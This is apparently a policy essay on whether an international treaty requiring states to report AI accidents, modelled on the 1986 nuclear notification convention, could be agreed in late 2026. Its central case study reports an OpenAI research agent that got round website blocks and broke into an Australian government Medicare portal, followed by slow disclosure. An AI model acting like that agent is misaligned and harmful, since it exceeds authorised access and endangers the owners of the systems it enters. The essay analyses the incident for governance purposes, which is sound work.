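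Some writers expect rules made under pressure to be bad. An article on the American legal site Lawfare argues that lawmakers who act quickly on new technology usually get the details wrong, and that the mistakes outlast the technology being regulated. The article is about American law on tools such as AI companions, not treaties, but the problem could be worse for a treaty because the parties would have to agree on any correction.

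A hurried response can also be too weak. In September 2026, after reports that AI agents had got into American government websites, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" pledge. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the pledge leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone.

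The shock may instead drive countries to compete harder. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes the American reaction to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. To speed up American research, Congress put billions into education within a year and tripled the National Science Foundation's budget by 1959.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines the same worry with a mathematical model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks. Each country in the model compares the value of leading with the value of following. A disaster would hurt both countries, whoever caused it, so the harm is the same whether a country leads or follows and doesn't affect its choice. In the model, a "Chernobyl moment" that convinced everyone of the danger would therefore leave each country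 just as eager to be first.

For example, suppose leading is worth 100 points and following is worth nothing, and the leader's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that takes 500 points from each country. The leader can expect to gain 50 points (100 minus 50) and the follower can expect to lose 50, so leading is better by 100. Now suppose a warning convinces both countries that a disaster would take 1,000 points from each. The leader then expects 0 and the follower expects to lose 100, so leading is still better by 100.

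The result is worse if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose each country puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent if it leads and 20 percent if its rival does.

| Expected advantage of leading, in points | Disaster costs 500 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems seem equally risky | 100 | 100 |
| The rival's system seems riskier | 150 | 200 |

In the second row, the warning makes each country more eager to win. This is the model's most troubling result, because governments commonly trust their own engineers more than other countries' engineers.

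But the comparison assumes that somebody will deploy the system, and a treaty could add the option that nobody does. In the example, stopping together is worth 0 to each country. When the loss from a disaster is 500, the leader expects a payoff of 50 and would rather go ahead. Once the loss rises above 1,000, even the leader would do better if everyone stopped. A warning could therefore make a joint halt attractive while leaving the race unchanged, provided each country could check that the other had stopped. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* allows for a related exception, a disaster severe enough to make governments impose liability on developers or require the winner to share its gains.

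The 1986 treaties were thin, but they dealt with a real failure, the Soviet silence about the accident, and both superpowers signed them despite their rivalry. The race model helps explain why, since reporting a reactor accident does not help a rival get ahead. Limits on AI development would not have this advantage.

### Is Chernobyl the right comparison?

Krueger thinks people who expect an AI Chernobyl are using the wrong "reference class", the group of past events from which they predict the next one. He argues that the world could learn from Chernobyl afterwards because most of it was unharmed, and that it may not get that chance with AI. He prefers the comparison with nuclear weapons.

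Fauchet also cites nuclear weapons, which several countries have but none has used in war since 1945. He takes this as proof that the world can build guardrails around a dangerous technology. It is weak evidence for an AI treaty, because fear of retaliation probably explains much of that restraint, and a company training a model faces no obvious equivalent. Formal limits on nuclear weapons have also weakened. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* notes that the expiry of the New START treaty in 2026 left the United States and Russia without a binding arms control agreement for the first time in over fifty years.

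Defenders of the comparison answer that the rivals did cooperate for decades. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) argues that rival powers have contained nuclear and cyber threats before and could do so again out of an instinct for survival. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) addresses a more practical doubt, maintaining that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That would remove one excuse for refusing a treaty, although a country could still refuse inspections that would work.

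The useful nuclear comparison depends on the type of agreement. Chernobyl is a reasonable guide to a treaty under which states would report AI accidents, because it led to a treaty of that kind for reactors. Arms control is a closer comparison for a ban on superintelligence, and its history gives much less reason to expect a quick result.

### Starting with a light treaty

A duty to report might also be a first step towards stricter rules. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours early agreements that keep stronger ones possible. Governments could define which AI capabilities worry them and start tracking where AI chips are. They could also ban data centres on submarines or in bunkers, which would make AI projects harder to hide. The Canadian policy institute CIGI has proposed a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. In a framework convention, states usually accept general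 duties first and leave stricter ones to later agreements.

Law professor Peter Salib made a similar case for American state law in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025). He defended New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, which required large AI developers to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters. Critics called its terms vague and wanted a better federal law. Salib replied that nobody was offering one, so rejecting the bill would leave no law. The same reasoning applies to a light treaty if the alternative is no treaty. It works less well if governments would otherwise have kept negotiating a stronger one.

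The speed of AI development is a problem for this approach. The ozone treaty began with modest limits that governments later tightened, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. It discusses a different kind of two-stage agreement, in which states would accept limits immediately and decide later how prepared they must be before relaxing them. This would avoid the risk that states never tighten modest limits, but it brings back the original difficulty of persuading them to accept strict limits first.

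Another danger is that the first agreement becomes the last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the main treaty on outer space has gone effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years. The Early Notification Convention has a similar record. Its central phrase is still undefined, and its duty to report still does not cover nuclear weapons. Governments did agree to the Convention on Nuclear Safety eight years later, in 1994, but it produced no international inspections.

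A light AI treaty would be most useful if it gave governments something a stricter treaty would need. A register of AI chips would do this, because nobody can enforce a limit on training without knowing where the chips are. A duty to report accidents would help less. Governments would learn what had gone wrong, and this might persuade some of them to act, but they would still have to build a way to check compliance with a training limit.

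## Which conditions of 1986 hold for AI in 2026

An AI treaty modelled on the Early Notification Convention would oblige governments to tell one another about serious AI accidents. Five conditions helped governments agree on the 1986 treaty. The drafters had an existing text to turn into a treaty and an organisation to host them, other countries could measure the fallout, the Soviet government had reasons to cooperate, and the duties were light enough for most governments to accept. Light duties look like the condition most likely to hold for AI in late 2026, while the ability of other states to detect harm seems the least likely.

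| Condition | 1986 | AI in late 2026 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text to convert | Guidelines written for governments | Reporting rules written mostly for companies | Partly |
| A host for talks | The IAEA, with both superpowers as members | Several candidates, each with a serious gap | Partly |
| Harm that others can detect | Swedish detectors picked up the fallout in about two days | Australia learned of a break-in only when the company reported it | Mostly not |
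| A responsible state with reason to cooperate | The Soviet Union wanted to repair its reputation | OpenAI apologised, but the US government rejects global controls | Unclear |
| Light duties | Report accidents and keep running reactors | Report accidents and keep developing AI | Probably |

The best evidence on several of these comes from Australia, which in 2026 found itself in something like Sweden's position.

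### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set an AI agent to research public spending on medicines. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. Websites repeatedly blocked this one, and it "found a way around those blocks", according to Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese (*Press conference*, 2026).

The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June Canberra time, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on the country's health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. It describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of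 OpenAI's public models.

The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or login details. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) described three other government systems as potentially compromised, and in November Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relayed a Guardian report that the agent had accessed them.

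| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and alerts the national cyber security centre | 88 |
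| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The Australian government then added nine days. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay and the choice of inbox.

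The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's official inquiry, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, agreed that OpenAI's notice was inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures. Officials had designed and tested them for malicious attacks, but this incident had no attacker. Staff were unsure whether the incident was anything new, so nobody considered its wider implications early on.

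### What Australia did next

Albanese announced the inquiry on the day he disclosed the breach. He also referred the case to a parliamentary committee on AI and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Within days, the government had told departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

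On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the inquiry's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the rules would cover every company that develops frontier AI (the most advanced models) and wants to operate in Australia. They would also cover "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

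The inquiry recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also asked officials to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites, and it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

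Australia was turning towards regulation before the breach. *Keep Australians safe*, an earlier government policy, relied on existing laws and a new institute to test AI and share information about its risks. By July 2026, Albanese was planning to end the case-by-case approach and set up an AI office in his department, as FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026) reported. When news of the breach broke in September, the government could add mandatory reporting to legislation it was already preparing. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) described mandatory reporting as a possibility the next day. This is roughly what Kingdon's theory would predict on a national scale, since the incident advanced existing plans.

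### Who must tell whom

The 1986 drafters began with guidelines that government experts had written for governments, whereas most of the AI rules set out what companies should report to a public authority.

| Arrangement | Who reports | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Binding |
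| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it | The same authorities, with set deadlines | Voluntary to sign |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Binding |
| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone who chooses to use it | No fixed recipient | Voluntary |
| Australia's planned law | Frontier AI companies operating there | The Australian government | Planned for 2027 |
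| US-Chinese channel | The two governments | Each other | Agreed in September 2026 |

Under the EU's AI Act, developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets the deadline for a first report at two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. One office receives reports concerning any of the 27 member states, which makes the EU's system the closest existing equivalent to a cross-border warning system for AI, but countries outside the EU have no right to a warning from it.

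California's deadline is fifteen days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the Medicare breach would probably not have counted. If it had, OpenAI would have reported it to emergency officials in California, who have no duty to tell the Australian government.

The 2025 framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, lists 29 kinds of information about an AI incident and treats seven as essential. It is the closest match in form to the IAEA's 1985 notification guidelines, because it is also non-binding advice from an intergovernmental body. Drafters could use it much as the experts of 1986 used the guidelines' list of data. But the guidelines also advised on when one state should notify another, which the OECD's list does not cover.

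The only arrangement between rival governments is very new. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House said that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, and Chinese state media confirmed it, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel lets each government contact the other about an AI incident, but does not in itself settle which incidents they must report.

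Negotiators today would have good material on what a report should contain and how quickly a company should send it. They would have to write the duty of states to report to each other almost from scratch. The 1984 assistance guidelines suggest that drafting it need not take long, but governments would have to send their experts first.

### Possible hosts

No AI body has all three of the advantages the IAEA had in 1986: a Board that could order a treaty draft within 25 days of the Chernobyl accident, staff who could write one, and both superpowers as members.

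The network of national AI institutes has the technical knowledge. Nine countries, including Australia and the United States, formed it with the EU in November 2024, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods for testing models but don't negotiate treaties. China was not among the founders.

Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The dialogue is a forum for discussion and lacks the IAEA's power to convene a drafting group and pass its text to a conference for adoption. The Assembly could commission a treaty, but US President Donald Trump told it in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist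 scheme" to control AI, according to AAP News' *'Wait and see'*.

The OECD may be the most practical choice for a first text. It has permanent staff, the United States is a member, and governments negotiated the 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention there. Countries outside the OECD have since joined that convention. China could in principle join an AI treaty the same way, though it might well refuse one it had no part in writing.

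Australia could also try to gather a group of willing states, as it helped to do in May 1986. In September 2026 it joined more than 20 countries, among them Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and South Africa, in a statement that AI must remain under human control. Albanese told the General Assembly that week that great powers alone could not carry out the UN's mission (Global Issues, *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law*, 2026). Such a group could write a decent text quickly, but a notification treaty matters most for the United States and China, where the leading developers work.

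### Detecting the harm

Radioactive dust sets off detectors no matter who released it, whereas an AI agent that breaks into a computer may leave traces that somebody has to look for. For 83 days, nobody in the Australian government appears to have noticed the intrusion into the Medicare portal. OpenAI found it only when the company reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". After OpenAI told Services Australia about the weakness, staff there confirmed it within five days.

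After Chernobyl, any government with a damaged reactor had to assume that its neighbours would find out, so it gained little by staying silent. But a government that learns of an AI incident abroad involving one of its companies may reasonably expect that nobody else will notice. Other parties to an AI treaty would therefore need its warning more than Sweden did in 1986. They would also have trouble telling whether it was keeping its promise to warn them, which would make the promise harder to enforce.

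Some AI accidents would be obvious without a detector, such as a power failure on the scale Hinton predicts, although Elmore argues that people might disagree for months about its cause. Governments may also get better at recognising these incidents with practice. PM&C expects more of them and points to later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic of comparable cases outside Australia. Those disclosures also came from the companies, so they are poor evidence that outsiders can detect such incidents themselves.

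### Cooperation and light duties

OpenAI cooperated, somewhat as Moscow did after its first weeks of silence. The company apologised for the breach and for its slow response, and one of its executives apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry. The inquiry by Albanese's department described OpenAI's conduct after the first disclosure as constructive. The company had good reason to cooperate, because it had a reputation to protect and Australian legislation was on the way.

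But companies can't sign treaties, and the US government has felt much less pressure. Albanese took his complaint in 2026 to a chief executive, whereas the blame in 1986 fell on a government. Trump has called concerns about AI a hoax and said that limits would give ground to China, so an embarrassing incident at one American company seems unlikely to change his policy.

His administration still accepted the incident channel with China within days of rejecting a "globalist scheme". The two positions are compatible, because a channel lets governments talk about accidents without restricting anyone's research. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that Washington might accept a duty to report accidents even if it would not accept limits on development.

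Even a light reporting duty would lead to disputes over trade secrets, security and military uses. An honest account of how an agent broke into a server may reveal what an unreleased model can do, which is both a trade secret and useful to attackers. Military uses of AI would raise the same argument that nuclear weapons did in 1986, and the most likely outcome is a voluntary clause like the one adopted then.

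The third is blame. The Australian inquiry recommended exploring both the new criminal offence and protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. A company that expects a report to be used against it in court has a reason to delay reporting. The 1986 drafters avoided this conflict by leaving liability for the original accident out of both treaties. Australia could reduce the conflict by protecting prompt reports while punishing concealment, but it has not yet published any details.

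### An exercise: the 1986 articles and the Medicare breach

The Early Notification Convention covers only nuclear accidents, so it did not apply to the Medicare breach. Suppose that Australia and the United States had joined an AI treaty with the same structure before June 2026.

The United States would be the notifying state for OpenAI, which is an American company. Article 1 of the nuclear treaty covers accidents involving the activities of a state or of people and companies "under its jurisdiction or control". Private ownership would not by itself prevent this, since private companies own many American reactors too.

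The treaty's trigger might be an AI system acting without authorisation on computers outside its developer's control, instead of a release of radioactive material. The agent did this in another country. The remaining condition is that the effects "could be" significant for the other state. American officials could say that the portal held statistics and that nobody was hurt. Australian officials could answer that an agent able to run commands on a government server could have done much worse. Australia's argument is stronger because the test concerns possible effects. But the United States would apply the test, just as the Soviet Union would have applied Article 1 in April 1986.

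**When would the duty begin?** Article 2 requires a state to notify "forthwith", but a state can report only what it knows. OpenAI knew by 12 August. If it had told the US government that day and the US government had passed the news on, the Australian government would have known roughly four weeks sooner. No notification rule could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew.

**What data would it send?** Most of the items in Article 5 have a reasonable counterpart.

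| Article 5 | AI counterpart | In the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Time, location and nature of the accident | When and where the system got in, and what it did | 19 June in Canberra; unauthorised access to the statistics portal |
| Facility or activity involved | The model and its task | An internal agent researching medical spending |
| Assumed cause | Why it exceeded its limits | It kept meeting blocks and tried other routes |
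| Composition and quantity of the release | Files it read, copied or changed | Parts of program files and settings, a list of files, one test file |
| Weather and likely spread | Other systems at risk from the same agent or weakness | Possibly three more government systems |
| Monitoring results | Server logs and the developer's record of the agent's steps | OpenAI offered supporting evidence |
| Protective measures | Stopping the agent and repairing the weakness | Services Australia started repairs while it was still investigating |

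The model fails at an earlier step, when the government has to learn of the accident. A government licenses its nuclear plants, knows where they are, and requires their operators to report accidents to a regulator. In the Medicare case, OpenAI held nearly all the data in the right-hand column, and the US government would have known only what the company chose to tell it. The treaty would therefore need a domestic law requiring companies to report to their own government immediately. The pledge that AI executives signed with Trump in September does not replace such a law.

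OpenAI bypassed its own government and emailed the affected agency directly. This could have been faster than going through Washington, but it failed, partly because there was no contact point like those in the nuclear treaty. A contact point with a line to senior officials might have saved Australia most of the nine days it took after the email for word to reach the prime minister's office.

Australia's planned law would make this direct route compulsory. It could operate without American cooperation, but it would depend on companies wanting to do business in Australia. PM&C seems aware of this, since it advises the government to attract AI research "to maximise leverage" over the companies. Many smaller or poorer countries have little such leverage. A duty like the one in Article 2 of the nuclear treaty would protect them better, because it does not depend on the size of a country's market.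 The safest design would probably require the company to tell its own government and the affected one at the same time.

Some cases would not fit either route. A reactor stands in one country, but an AI agent can belong to a company in one state, run on servers in a second and take instructions from a customer in a third. The treaty would have to specify which of the three states must report. If someone downloads a model and runs it privately, there may be no company watching what it does, and therefore nobody who knows enough to send a report.

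### Is a window open in late 2026?

There are signs that governments are moving to act on AI. Besides the statement by more than 20 countries, French President Emmanuel Macron urged governments to act immediately and avoid repeating their mistakes with social media. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would each create a federal regulator for frontier AI, though none is law.

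Some of the companies are also asking for limits. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but doubted the measure OpenAI had suggested. These proposals go much further than reporting accidents, so a company that is serious about them should find a duty to report easy to accept.

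The signs against are stronger at the level of governments. Trump's speech is the clearest, and secrecy is another. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that American officials would not disclose how their arrangements for testing new models worked. Australia, which wants more openness from companies, at first withheld the full report of its own inquiry, apparently on national security grounds. Governments that withhold such information from their own citizens may not be eager to share it with other countries.

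The Medicare breach was also a very small shock. Albanese called its direct effects minor. The Group of Seven asked for a specific treaty within about ten days of Chernobyl, whereas by early December 2026, ten weeks after the breach became public, Australia's response still consisted mainly of plans for a national law.

An agreement to limit AI development therefore looks unachievable, at least while the present American policy lasts. There may be a small chance of an agreement on reporting accidents, and the channel between the United States and China is the one to watch. The two governments could fill a gap in the existing AI rules by specifying which incidents they will report to each other.
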